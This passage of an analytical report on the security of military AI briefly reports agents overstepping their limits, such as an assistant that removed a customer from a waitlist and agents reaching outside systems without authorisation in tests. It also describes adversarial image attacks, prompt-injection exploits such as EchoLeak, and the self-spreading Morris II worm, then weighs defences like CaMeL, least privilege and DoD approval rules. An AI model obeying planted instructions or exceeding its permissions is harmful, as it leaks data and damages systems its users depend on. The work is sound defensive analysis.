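| Alyukov and colleagues | Plain yes-or-no questions, some narrow | False claim confirmed | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | Neutral, biased and manipulative wording | Russian state-linked source cited | 18% |
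| Demos | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | Claim endorsed or treated as legitimate | 16.6% |
| GDI | Only topics without mainstream coverage | Claim repeated, even with a caveat | 70–71% |

GDI's figure includes answers that repeated a claim in order to question it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (roughly 20% of all its answers), and Mistral did so in 48% (roughly 34% of all its answers).

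The 5% figure is probably the best guide to what an ordinary user meets, but intelligence analysts often work in data voids. GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact. Claude repeated the Russian ministry's claim but added that it could find no independent confirmation. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 known propaganda sites to exclude, those sites almost disappeared from its search results, but about as many answers agreed with the false claims as before. Other sites may have repeated the same stories. The sample was only 34 pairs of answers.

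Such pages can also enter a model's training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use for training.

### Changing an image to change the answer

To a model, a photograph is a grid of numbers, usually from 0 to 255, for the brightness of each colour at each point. An attacker looks for a small change to these numbers that causes a large error. If *x* is the image, *y* the correct answer, *f* the model and *L* its loss, which rises as the model's answer gets worse, the attacker's problem is

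$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here δ is the change to the image, and under the condition no number in the grid may change by more than ε. If ε is small enough, a person sees no difference between the two pictures.

Small changes to an image can add up to a large effect on a model's output because an image contains so many numbers. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million. Suppose that changing any one of them by a single step moves the model's score for "tank" by a millionth. An attacker who moves all of them two steps in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 6, which cuts the odds of "tank" against any other answer by a factor of about 400. Real models are more complicated, but their response to small changes is often roughly additive in this way. An attacker who has the model's weights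 can calculate which way to move each number, while one without them can attack similar open models and hope that the same change works on the target.

This calculation assumes that the attacker can edit the file. An enemy who wants to hide a tank from a drone can only change the tank itself, and distance, haze, viewing angle and the camera's processing all alter a painted pattern before it reaches the model. In a satellite image where each pixel covers an area 30 centimetres across, a tank seven metres long and three and a half wide fills about 270 pixels, too few to show a fine pattern. In 2017 Jiajun Lu and colleagues photographed altered stop signs from various distances and angles, and the models they tested still recognised most of them.

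Attackers responded by giving up on invisibility. They design a conspicuous patch or set of stickers, *p*, and choose the pattern that works best on average over many simulated views *t*:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_t\left[L(f(t(x, p)),\, y)\right]$$

Kevin Eykholt and colleagues describe a similar attack in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018). Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a model read it as a speed limit sign in about 85% of video frames from a moving car. A vehicle under trees is harder to disguise than a road sign, which is flat, close and always faces the driver.

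Anyone who publishes pictures can still attack a model by making changes that people cannot see. If a military staff feeds a model photographs from social media, an enemy may have edited them.

### DARPA's two programmes

DARPA (2019), the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) partly in response to stop-sign attacks. Most defences at the time protected against specific, known attacks, and GARD was meant to find broader defences. It also produced shared tools for testing. DARPA (2021) described Armory, a testbed that runs repeatable attacks against a defence, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that began outside the programme. According to ExecutiveGov (2021), GARD also produced a public collection of photographs of real adversarial patches. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new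 technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that GARD's technology passed to the CDAO in 2024.

The current effort is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), for which DARPA invited proposals in March 2025. It aims to build a red team that attacks AI on ground and air vehicles under realistic conditions. DARPA says researchers have mostly shown such attacks in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model, so nobody knows how well they would work in a real operation. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025) lists poisoned data, stolen models and adversarial patches that obey physical limits among the threats.

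SABER doesn't cover the assistants that staff use. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the programme's scenarios don't include foundation models or LLMs because it is about discriminative AI, meaning models that classify or detect.

That leaves out vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in text. Published attacks on them often succeed when the picture is a digital file. Zhaoyi Li and colleagues, in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), used open models to alter pictures so that commercial models would describe a different scene chosen by the attacker. No colour value changed by more than 16 steps out of 255. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. A 2026 follow-up, *Pushing the Frontier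 of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, reported success rates of 100% against GPT-5, 97% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30% against Claude 4. Another model judged whether the descriptions matched, so the rates may be somewhat off. Newer models have replaced all of these, and the pictures were ordinary photographs rather than military imagery. The gap between Claude and the others suggests that a buyer should test the particular model it intends to use.

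### Catching the false answer

An analyst who receives a surprising answer can start by opening its sources. She should count origins rather than documents, since five reports that go back to one ministry or one clerk's account are one source. A list of links isn't enough. Alyukov and colleagues note that chatbots often cite pages that contradict their answers, and GDI found that one of Claude's two ways of searching the web produced no citations.

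An analyst can check an image against data from a different kind of sensor. There is no particular reason to expect a painted pattern that fools a model reading photographs to fool a radar system too. If an attack fools the camera and radar systems 10% of the time each, and the failures are independent, it fools both 1% of the time. That figure does not hold if both systems share a model or if the enemy has built a decoy that looks right to both. Sending the same altered file to a second vision-language model is a much weaker check, because these attacks often transfer between models.

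The user can also ask a colleague to check the picture, but a second person adds less protection than one might expect. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews on a simulated flight task followed wrong automated advice as often as people working alone. Training about this risk reduced such errors, but it didn't help people notice problems that the automation had failed to report. The colleague should therefore examine the picture before seeing the model's output.

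Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 45%.

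The closest military evidence is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public rather than trained analysts, but GenAI.mil's users have had the portal for less than a year, and many of them probably know only a little about AI.

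## Agents with access to military systems

An analyst can check a summary corrupted by planted text before acting on it, but an agent that reads the same text may change a record or send a message before anyone can intervene. *MATRA* (2026), a threat analysis of the open-source agent OpenClaw, compares prompt injection to code injection in ordinary software, because the planted text takes effect with whatever powers the agent has.

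An attacker who hijacks the logistics officer's assistant therefore doesn't need her password. If the assistant can read the division's orders, query the maintenance database and send mail, the attacker can do all of this through it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes an invented organisation whose purchasing agent has broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, then gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments, making it the "confused deputy" that David C described. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took these actions.

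Some attacks aim to destroy data rather than steal it. In July 2025 an update to Amazon's Q programming assistant contained a prompt telling the agent to delete files and shut down servers, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*. Amazon issued a patch two days later.

Agents can also do harm when nobody has attacked them. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, then could not undo the removal. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that their own agents had reached external systems without authorisation during tests.

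### Three conditions for stealing data

An agent can leak secrets to an outsider if it has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, though a hijacked agent could still delete files or write a false report.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, met all three conditions. Copilot could read an employee's mail and files, and anyone could send the employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot's search could add the attacker's email to the model's input alongside internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions and wrote its answer in a form that made the employee's software send some of the internal data to an outside server. The employee didn't have to click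 on anything. An earlier Copilot flaw, which researchers found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July, did require a click, according to *Trust No AI* (2024).

According to Reddy and Gujral (2025) in *EchoLeak*, the security company Aim Security built a working demonstration of the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May, and both companies disclosed it publicly on 11 June. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injections, a filter for outside links and a list of permitted servers, but the researchers got past all of them.

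Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the vulnerability's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5. EchoLeak is good evidence that an outsider could have stolen data from a widely used and defended product, but it doesn't show how often such thefts happen.

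The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. Again, no victims were publicly known. The outgoing request came from the service's servers, so a victim's employer might not have seen it on its own network. An armed force that rents an agent could miss such a request for the same reason.

| Condition | EchoLeak | ShadowLeak | The logistics officer's assistant |
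|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Mail and internal files | A Gmail inbox | Orders, unit reports, maintenance records |
| Untrusted text | An email from outside | An email from outside | A contractor's attachment |
| Way out | Content that loads when the answer appears | Web browsing | Mail |

A closed network removes most routes to the outside, but a hijacked agent could still leak information within the network, for example by emailing a plan to a disloyal clerk who isn't cleared to read it.

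### Messages that copy themselves

An injected message can also spread from one AI assistant to another. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built an experimental worm called Morris II. They sent an email containing a malicious prompt to an AI email assistant, which saved it in its document store. When the assistant later retrieved that email to help write a reply, the model copied the prompt and sensitive information into the reply. The recipient's assistant then saved the reply and could spread the prompt in the same way. The researchers ran Morris II only in a test environment.

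Whether such a worm spreads depends on how many other assistants each infected one goes on to infect. If an assistant sends *n* messages to people with similar assistants, a share *c* of the messages contains the prompt, and a share *f* of those are later retrieved and obeyed, the average number of new infections is

$$R = n \times c \times f$$

and the worm dies out if *R* stays below 1. With invented figures of 50 messages, half of them infected, and an *f* of 10%, *R* is 2.5 and the worm spreads quickly. If better models reduce *f* to 1%, *R* falls to 0.25. So a model that resists most injections can stop a worm even though it would still lose to a determined attacker now and then. People who read outgoing messages before approving them reduce *c*. Armed forces have a particular reason to worry about *n*, since a headquarters sends the same report to many units.

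### The agents that the US military has announced

Most of the announced agents do paperwork. In July 2026 the department's generative AI task force visited Pearl Harbor, built more than 20 custom agents for sailors and helped automate operational reports and briefings, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Under Fire After US Defence Department Caught Asking AI Chatbot*. The visit became known for a photograph of an officer's screen, which showed a prompt that appeared to be for help "building an agent to create a war". A Pentagon official told Newsweek that WAR stood for Weekly Action Report. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that ChatGPT Mil could be used, for example, to fill in travel forms.

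Agent Network is far more ambitious. It is one of seven leading projects in the department's AI strategy of January 2026, although Edwards dated its launch to the summer. Its stated purpose is to develop agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to striking it.

The announcements don't specify any of these agents' permissions, including which databases they can read, whether they can change records, and which actions a person has to approve. At least one user could not connect GenAI.mil to the inbox in September, as Vincent reported, but others may have more access.

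GenAI.mil already meets two of the conditions for data theft: it holds sensitive unclassified data, and it reads uploaded files and web pages. Connecting it to mail would add an obvious way to send that data out, so the department should treat that step as a major security decision, even if users see it as a small convenience. For Agent Network, theft may be less of a concern than manipulated plans. A hijacked planning agent could move a unit to the wrong place or change the order in which commanders look at targets without ever contacting the outside world.

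### Official advice on limiting agents

Cybersecurity agencies in five allied countries have advised much more caution. NSA (2026) announced their joint guidance on 30 April and said it covered the defence sector. CISA (2026), America's civilian cybersecurity agency, followed a day later and listed the partners from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Battle management is both risky and sensitive, so the US Defense Department is pursuing a project that advice from the NSA, one of its own agencies, appears to rule out, at least for now. The guidance also suggests that some low-value processes could be abolished.

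Its main technical advice is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its current task requires. An agent should also never have more access than the person it works for, so its permissions should be at most

$$P_{\text{agent}} = P_{\text{user}} \cap P_{\text{task}}$$

The logistics officer can read hundreds of files and write to anyone in the division. To prepare her morning summary, the assistant needs only read-only access to the unit reports and maintenance database, and permission to write to the commander. With these limits, a hijacked assistant could still send the commander a false summary, but it could not fetch a personnel file or email an outsider. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want software to check permissions at every request, because an approval given when the agent started may be out of date. They also recommend credentials that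 expire when the job is done.

People should approve actions that could do serious harm or are hard to undo, such as deleting important records or sending data out of the network. Under the guidance, the system's designers or operators must choose these actions, since a hijacked agent could classify its own request as harmless. However, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that tired reviewers will approve unsafe actions. Suppose the officer reviews 100 requests a day and one in 5,000 is hostile. She would see a hostile request about once every 50 working days, and by then she would probably be approving from habit. It is better to ask for her approval rarely and to show her the actual recipient and text of what would be sent.

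Isolation limits the damage when other measures fail. The agent runs in a sandbox, a closed environment with little or no access to other systems. But *MATRA* found that a sandbox that stops an agent's programs from contacting the internet can still leave other routes open, such as messages and content that loads when an answer appears. EchoLeak used content of this kind. Isolating an agent therefore requires finding every channel, including those in the software that displays its answers.

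Logs can help investigators after an incident if the agent can't change them. In another hypothetical case from the guidance, an insider asks a maintenance agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to do both, so it does. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to review any deletion request before it is carried out. The logs should also record what the agent read. Otherwise, investigators may see that it sent a plan to the wrong person but never find the document that caused the error.

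Two later publications are more specific. In May the NSA issued security advice on the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to tools. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to consider live monitoring and ways to halt an agent, which logs alone don't provide.

### Separating the plan from the documents

None of these measures stops a planted document from influencing an agent's choice of action. Some newer designs do, but Nasr and colleagues left them out of their tests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the rule behind these designs, which is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

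The simplest way to follow this rule is to fix the plan before the model reads any data. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, then before seeing any calendar entries, the model plans to read the calendar and write to the boss's address. A hostile entry can change the email's content, but it can't add a recipient. For a task with many documents, a separate model without tools can read each one and return only a number. Forty models could each extract the count of serviceable vehicles from one unit's report, and ordinary software could add the counts. A hostile report could then falsify only its own figure, which its author could have done anyway.

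CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) extends this approach to more complicated tasks. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between a model that plans and a model that reads. Suppose the officer asks for a summary of the readiness reports and wants it sent to the commander.

1. The planning model receives her request and a description of the tools, but none of the reports. It writes a short program, which in simplified form would be:

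```
reports = search_store("readiness reports")
summary = reading_model("Summarise these reports", reports)
send_mail(to="commander", body=summary)
```

2. Special software runs the program one line at a time. It stores the search results under the name `reports` without showing them to the planning model.
3. The reading model, which has no tools, receives the reports and returns a summary.
4. The software labels every value with its origin and the people allowed to read it. A value made from several others inherits all their restrictions.
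5. Before any tool acts, the software compares the labels with a security policy. It blocks a forbidden action or asks the user.

If a report contains an instruction to email the readiness table to an outsider, only the model that reads the report receives the instruction, and that model can't send email. At most, the instruction can corrupt the summary.

The labels are needed when an address itself comes from a document. If the officer asks the assistant to send the summary to the contact named in a letter, whoever wrote the letter chooses the recipient, and the fixed plan offers no protection. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the sources of the summary and $R(x_i)$ the people who may read source $x_i$. A suitable policy allows the mail to recipient *r* only if

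$$r \in R(x_1) \cap R(x_2) \cap \dots \cap R(x_n)$$

so one report that the contact isn't allowed to read is enough to block it.

### What CaMeL costs

On the AgentDojo tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, no attacks succeeded against CaMeL, while 57.7% succeeded against an undefended agent. CaMeL completed 53.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.0% for the undefended agent. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, took the CaMeL figures from its developers because they couldn't fully reproduce them. The developers also reported that CaMeL needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. In a later comparison in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. SecureClaw's developers ran that test and had to adapt CaMeL for it, so the result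 may understate what CaMeL can do.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues got a better result with a much simpler method, in which another model removes suspicious text from everything the tools return. This method also stopped every attack, and it completed 74.1% of ordinary tasks. But they admit that AgentDojo's attacks are weak. A filter that depends on a model's judgement could fail against an attack written for it, as most of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested did. CaMeL's protection against added instructions comes from ordinary software, so an attacker can't get past it with clever wording. That protection is probably worth a good deal of lost convenience for a military agent with access to anything important.

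The protection depends on someone writing complete security policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that in one category of attack, 138 of 141 attempts succeeded against CaMeL with the policy checks switched off. Switching them on blocked every attack, but task success fell sharply. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested planted text that poses as data, instead of giving instructions, to make the reading model return a wrong value. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 25.0% against CaMeL without policies. Adding policies reduced the rate only to 23.1%, because the software lost some of the labels when the reading model extracted a value. A stricter version reduced the rate to zero.

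### Tasks that don't fit a fixed plan

Some work can't be planned without reading the documents. For example, a planning model that can't read the officer's checklist can't know its steps in advance. In one such test for *The LLMbda Calculus*, the planning model wrote a program that could call any tool the file asked for. This did what the user wanted, but it gave control back to whoever had written the file. CaMeL asks the user to approve such actions, which again relies on a reviewer who may be tired. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this the deepest open problem in the field. It also notes that CaMeL doesn't try to prevent misleading summaries and that information can leak indirectly, for example through an error that an attacker triggers on purpose.

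Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder still to protect, because they normally look at the screen before each step. This could matter for old military software that agents can operate only through the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out branches for everything that might appear. The average plan contained 41 tool calls, compared with about five in AgentDojo. Large commercial models kept up to 57% of their usual performance. An attacker could no longer add steps, but a fake button could still steer the agent into a harmful branch of its own plan.

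Networks of agents create another gap. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave CaMeL to three agents: one that coordinated the work, one that searched a database and one that sent messages. They asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and planted an instruction in the database. The coordinating and database agents kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions from its user and also sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

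This rarely happened in their larger test. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when it protected each agent individually. Peters-Gill and colleagues reduced the rate to 0.0% by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. The strongest models lost only a little usefulness. Agent Network would need the same separation wherever one agent hands work to another, and every supplier's agents would have to preserve the labels.

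## How a military AI system is approved for use

Separating an agent's plan from the documents it reads helps a headquarters only if someone checks the design before staff use it. In the US Defense Department, an authorising official decides whether a system may be used. The official reviews the evidence about the system and accepts its remaining security risk in writing. This gives the system an authorisation to operate (ATO), which every system must have before it runs. The evidence comes from the Risk Management Framework, a seven-step process that the department adopted from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency.

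The *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) explains how to apply this process to AI. The first version came out in July 2024, and the second added controls for AI models a year later. The guide is advisory, and each military organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate, may adjust the guide to its needs and doesn't have to apply it to systems already in use. The framework itself is binding, so organisations must complete every step and document any departures from the standard controls.

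### The assistant in seven steps

In the *prepare* step, the logistics officer's division names the people responsible, lists the kinds of information her assistant will handle and sets the assistant's boundary, which defines everything the ATO will cover. The guide adds data scientists, privacy officers and lawyers to the usual cybersecurity team. It also recommends starting a data security plan before buying anything. The plan should address aggregation, the risk that individually harmless facts reveal a secret when combined.

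The guide divides an AI system into the model and the infrastructure layer, which is the computers, storage, network and security software that host the model. Only the infrastructure layer needs an ATO. A team assesses the model through a shorter process, Assess Only, and adds the results to the infrastructure's file. If the maintenance database and the mail server lie outside the assistant's boundary, each connection needs a written agreement on what the assistant may do there, partly so that the people who defend the mail server don't mistake the assistant for an intruder. These agreements matter even more for an agent that an attacker could hijack, because the worst damage may happen in someone else's system.

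In the *categorise* step, the division rates the harm that would follow if information leaked (confidentiality), if someone altered it (integrity) or if staff couldn't reach it (availability). The ratings are low, moderate and high. For each objective *o*, the system normally takes the highest rating of any type of information *t* that it holds:

$$\text{impact}_o(\text{system}) = \max_t\; \text{impact}_o(t)$$

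If policy documents are rated low for confidentiality and unit reports are rated moderate, the assistant takes the higher rating, moderate. Its integrity rating might be high, since a false readiness figure could lead commanders to send the wrong battalion. Taking the highest rating among separate types of information can miss aggregation, for the same reason that permission checks miss it. The guide therefore recommends reviewing the assistant's output, at least whenever its ATO comes up for renewal, to see whether its rating should change.

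The division then *selects* controls, which are standard safeguards with code numbers, such as AC-6 (least privilege). The Committee on National Security Systems, a group of federal agencies, publishes the controls for each rating, and the division adds or removes some to suit the system. The guide contributes most at this step. Its tables draw on ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems kept by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The catalogue's entries come from real attacks and red-team demonstrations.

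| Phase | Threats in the guide | Examples of the controls listed |
|---|---|---|
| Design and purchase | Compromised hardware, data, software or models from suppliers | Provenance records (SR-4), supplier reviews (SR-6) |
| Development | Poisoned training data, unauthorised access, wrong settings, theft of training data to build a substitute model | Least privilege (AC-6), control of changes (CM-3), integrity checks (SI-7), penetration testing (CA-8) |
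| Use | 23 entries, including evasion, injection, model extraction, membership inference and denial of service | Input validation (SI-10), output filtering (SI-15), limits on information flow (AC-4) |
| Monitoring | Evasion, floods of junk data, attempts to run up costs | Continuous monitoring (CA-7), vulnerability scanning (RA-5) |

The tables match controls to phases, not to individual attacks. For the use phase, the guide addresses all 23 threats with one general paragraph and a list of about 120 controls and sub-controls, so a division worried about model extraction can't tell which controls would help. The guide never mentions jailbreaks, and its single entry for "Injection Attacks" could equally refer to SQL injection. Penetration testing appears only in the development table, although the assistant's document store and tools contain no real data until people start using it. The guide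 fairly describes the tables as a starting point.

Engineers then *implement* the controls. The assistant runs in a commercial cloud, so it can inherit many of them from the host, such as encryption and data-centre guards. FedRAMP, the civilian government's approval for cloud services, is enough by itself only for public information. More sensitive data requires extra military controls, and the Defense Information Systems Agency can issue a provisional authorisation that the division's own official builds on. The guide also suggests packaging models in containers, self-contained bundles of software that let engineers return to an earlier version if a new one goes wrong.

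In the *assess* step, specialists check whether the controls work. They scan the infrastructure for known flaws, and engineers repair anything rated high or critical. The team then tests the model again, because a repair may have changed how it runs. The model's file should include its source, its training background, its scan and test results and, if applicable, a list of its software components. The guide states that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much evidence is enough.

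The official can now *authorise* the assistant, authorise it with conditions or refuse. If a serious flaw remains, the official must either refuse or record why the division should run the assistant anyway, with a plan for dealing with the flaw. According to the guide, authorising officials aren't responsible for a model's performance, though its test results should inform their decision. But security and performance are hard to separate for an LLM. If the assistant follows a planted instruction and leaves a damaged bridge out of its summary, that is both a security failure and a performance failure.

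The last step is to *monitor*. The division reviews the controls at least once a year and scans for flaws whenever it adds a model. It also watches for departures from expected behaviour and for queries meant to make monitoring use more resources. In some cases an official may accept the risk of not monitoring a system, but must justify the decision in writing. Such a decision would be hard to defend for an agent that can send mail. When the division retires the assistant, it has to destroy the weights and test results as well as the data.

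### Reusing an approval

If a second division wants to adopt the assistant, reciprocity allows its official to use the first division's evidence instead of repeating the tests, which saves months and money. The official still has to check that the evidence fits the new use.

Suppose the first division lets the assistant write only to addresses inside the headquarters, while the second wants it to answer contractors. Both use the same model, with the same test results. But the second assistant has private data, untrusted text and a way to send data outside the headquarters, which are the three conditions for stealing data. A prompt injection that was a nuisance in the first division could therefore leak data in the second. The second division can reuse the test results, but it needs to reassess whether the risk is acceptable.

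An Impact Level can mislead in a similar way. The IL5 certification of GenAI.mil's tools concerns how sensitive the data they hold may be. It does not show how often the model will follow an instruction hidden in a contractor's report.

### Where the process fits badly

According to the guide, adding a model to an approved system will typically not require a new authorisation, though the official can demand one and a change in risk should lead to one. Such a change can be hard to notice. In Gray Swan's July results, attackers succeeded ten times as often against one commercial model as against another. An armed force that switched to the weaker model could make its assistant much easier to hijack without any change in its firewall rules or scan results.

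The official could set a limit in advance on the success rate of attacks. Testers would repeat the same kinds of attack on each new version, and a rate above the limit would trigger a new approval decision. The guide contains no such limit and leaves performance thresholds to the CDAO and the system's owners. Even a good threshold for models would not cover changes in the document store, where a clerk could add a false report after the assessment.

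Approval is also difficult because vendors hold much of the evidence. The guide tells organisations to hold suppliers to the same security standards as themselves, and its controls include proof of a component's origin. A commercial developer can supply a list of software libraries, but that list won't reveal poisoned training text, and a division that rents the model can't scan the weights for backdoors itself. The official then has to rely on the vendor's word, on tests of the model's answers, or on checks by a central agency with better access. The official should demand evidence before anyone signs the contract, and the guide recommends including security standards in its terms.

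The hardest problem is that most of the controls were written for ordinary software. Input validation (SI-10) works well on a payroll form, which can reject anything in the date field that isn't a date. But a planted instruction in a contractor's report is valid English, so format rules won't exclude it. The division could install a classifier to detect such instructions and accurately record SI-10 as implemented, but the classifiers that Nasr and colleagues tested let through most attacks adapted to evade them.

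Other controls on the same list set firm limits. If the assistant's account has no permission to send email to outside addresses, the mail server will reject the message no matter how someone words the injection. An ATO is therefore much better evidence about the infrastructure than about the model inside it. An official with little time to review the file should probably focus on the assistant's permissions and connections.

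### The 2025 construct and NIST's overlays

In September 2025 the Department of War announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace what it described as a process of static checklists and manual work. Its five phases are design, build, test, onboard and operations. The first three roughly cover the old steps up to assessment. Automatic monitoring begins in the onboard phase, as the system goes into use, and staff follow the system's condition on live dashboards in the operations phase. The construct aims to replace authorisation based on a "snapshot in time" with authorisation that stays valid through continuous monitoring.

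The announcement doesn't mention AI, but continuous monitoring suits a system whose model may change several times a year. It would help only if the dashboard showed whether a new model was more vulnerable to prompt injection. Monitoring software can easily detect an altered file or a missing patch, but to detect this kind of change it would have to keep attacking the model and recording the results. Two months earlier, the Department of Defense had said in its guide that it still needed to define the requirements an AI system must meet for continuous authorisation.

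One of the construct's ten principles is to focus on "critical controls", the ones that matter most, which could be a useful correction to a list of 120 controls. The old framework hasn't disappeared, however. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the committee's June 2026 bill would standardise and modernise the Risk Management Framework across the services, which would have little point if the construct had already replaced it.

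In August 2025, NIST proposed a set of control overlays for AI. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of controls to one kind of system, adding some controls, dropping others and explaining how to apply the rest. NIST proposed separate overlays for generative AI assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. Military controls come from the same catalogue, so the division could use an overlay in the select step with little extra work. It would need the overlay for single agents as well as the one for assistants, because its assistant can send mail. Overlays could connect controls with particular attacks, which the guide fails to do, but they can't ensure that a classifier stops every attack.

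### What Congress ordered for 2026

Congress included three AI security duties in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. These duties move the department from advice towards binding rules.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI. The policy must explicitly address prompt injection and jailbreaks, as well as data leakage, model extraction, tampering, supply-chain attacks and attacks through model files such as pickle. It must also cover testing, auditing, monitoring and staff training. A separate report to Congress must assess current practice, including the risk from AI software that staff use without permission, and identify gaps. The Tailoring Guide could serve as a basis for the policy, but it doesn't satisfy the section because it is optional and doesn't mention jailbreaks.

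U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the department to draw up a security framework and then change its contracting rules so that companies that develop, host or store AI for it must follow the framework. The framework covers weights, training data and source code as well as finished systems. Its strictest requirements apply to the most capable models and should give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks. The section is Congress's response to the theft of weights, and for top models it seems to call for security towards the upper end of RAND's scale.

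The same section tells the department to weigh security against the disadvantages of slowing AI down. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the research group LawAI, doubt that the department will give the two equal weight. They point to Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026, in which he declared that "speed wins" and treated the danger of moving too slowly as greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment".

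Section 1533 creates a team under the head of the CDAO to develop a standard way to assess the department's AI models, including their performance, testing and security. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating future models. Congress set no pass marks. Basumallik and colleagues think this is partly sensible, because fixed thresholds in law would soon be out of date, but they criticise vague terms such as "governance structures".

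| Section | Duty | Deadline | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Department-wide security policy | 16 June 2026 | Unclear |
| 1512 | Report to the armed services committees | 31 August 2026 | Unclear |
| 1513 | Progress update to Congress | 16 June 2026 | Unclear |
| 1513 | Framework and contract rules | None | No date to meet |
| 1533 | Set up the assessment team | 1 June 2026 | Unclear |
| 1533 | Finish the assessment framework | 1 June 2027 | Not yet due |
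| 1533 | Assess all major AI systems | 1 January 2028 | Not yet due |

Outsiders have trouble checking whether the department met these deadlines because the act requires the reports and updates to go to congressional committees but not to be published. In July, Basumallik and colleagues listed the June deadlines for sections 1513 and 1533 without saying whether the department had met them. They looked for a separate committee on advanced AI, which the department had to establish by 1 April, and found no public sign of it by the end of June. The department may have missed that deadline or set up the committee without announcing it.

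One problem is that the act won't require an assessment of GenAI.mil until the system has been open for just over two years. The requirement also covers only "major" systems, those with at least 500 users a year in the department. A divisional assistant with 300 users would be exempt, and a targeting tool used by only a few dozen analysts might be too. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

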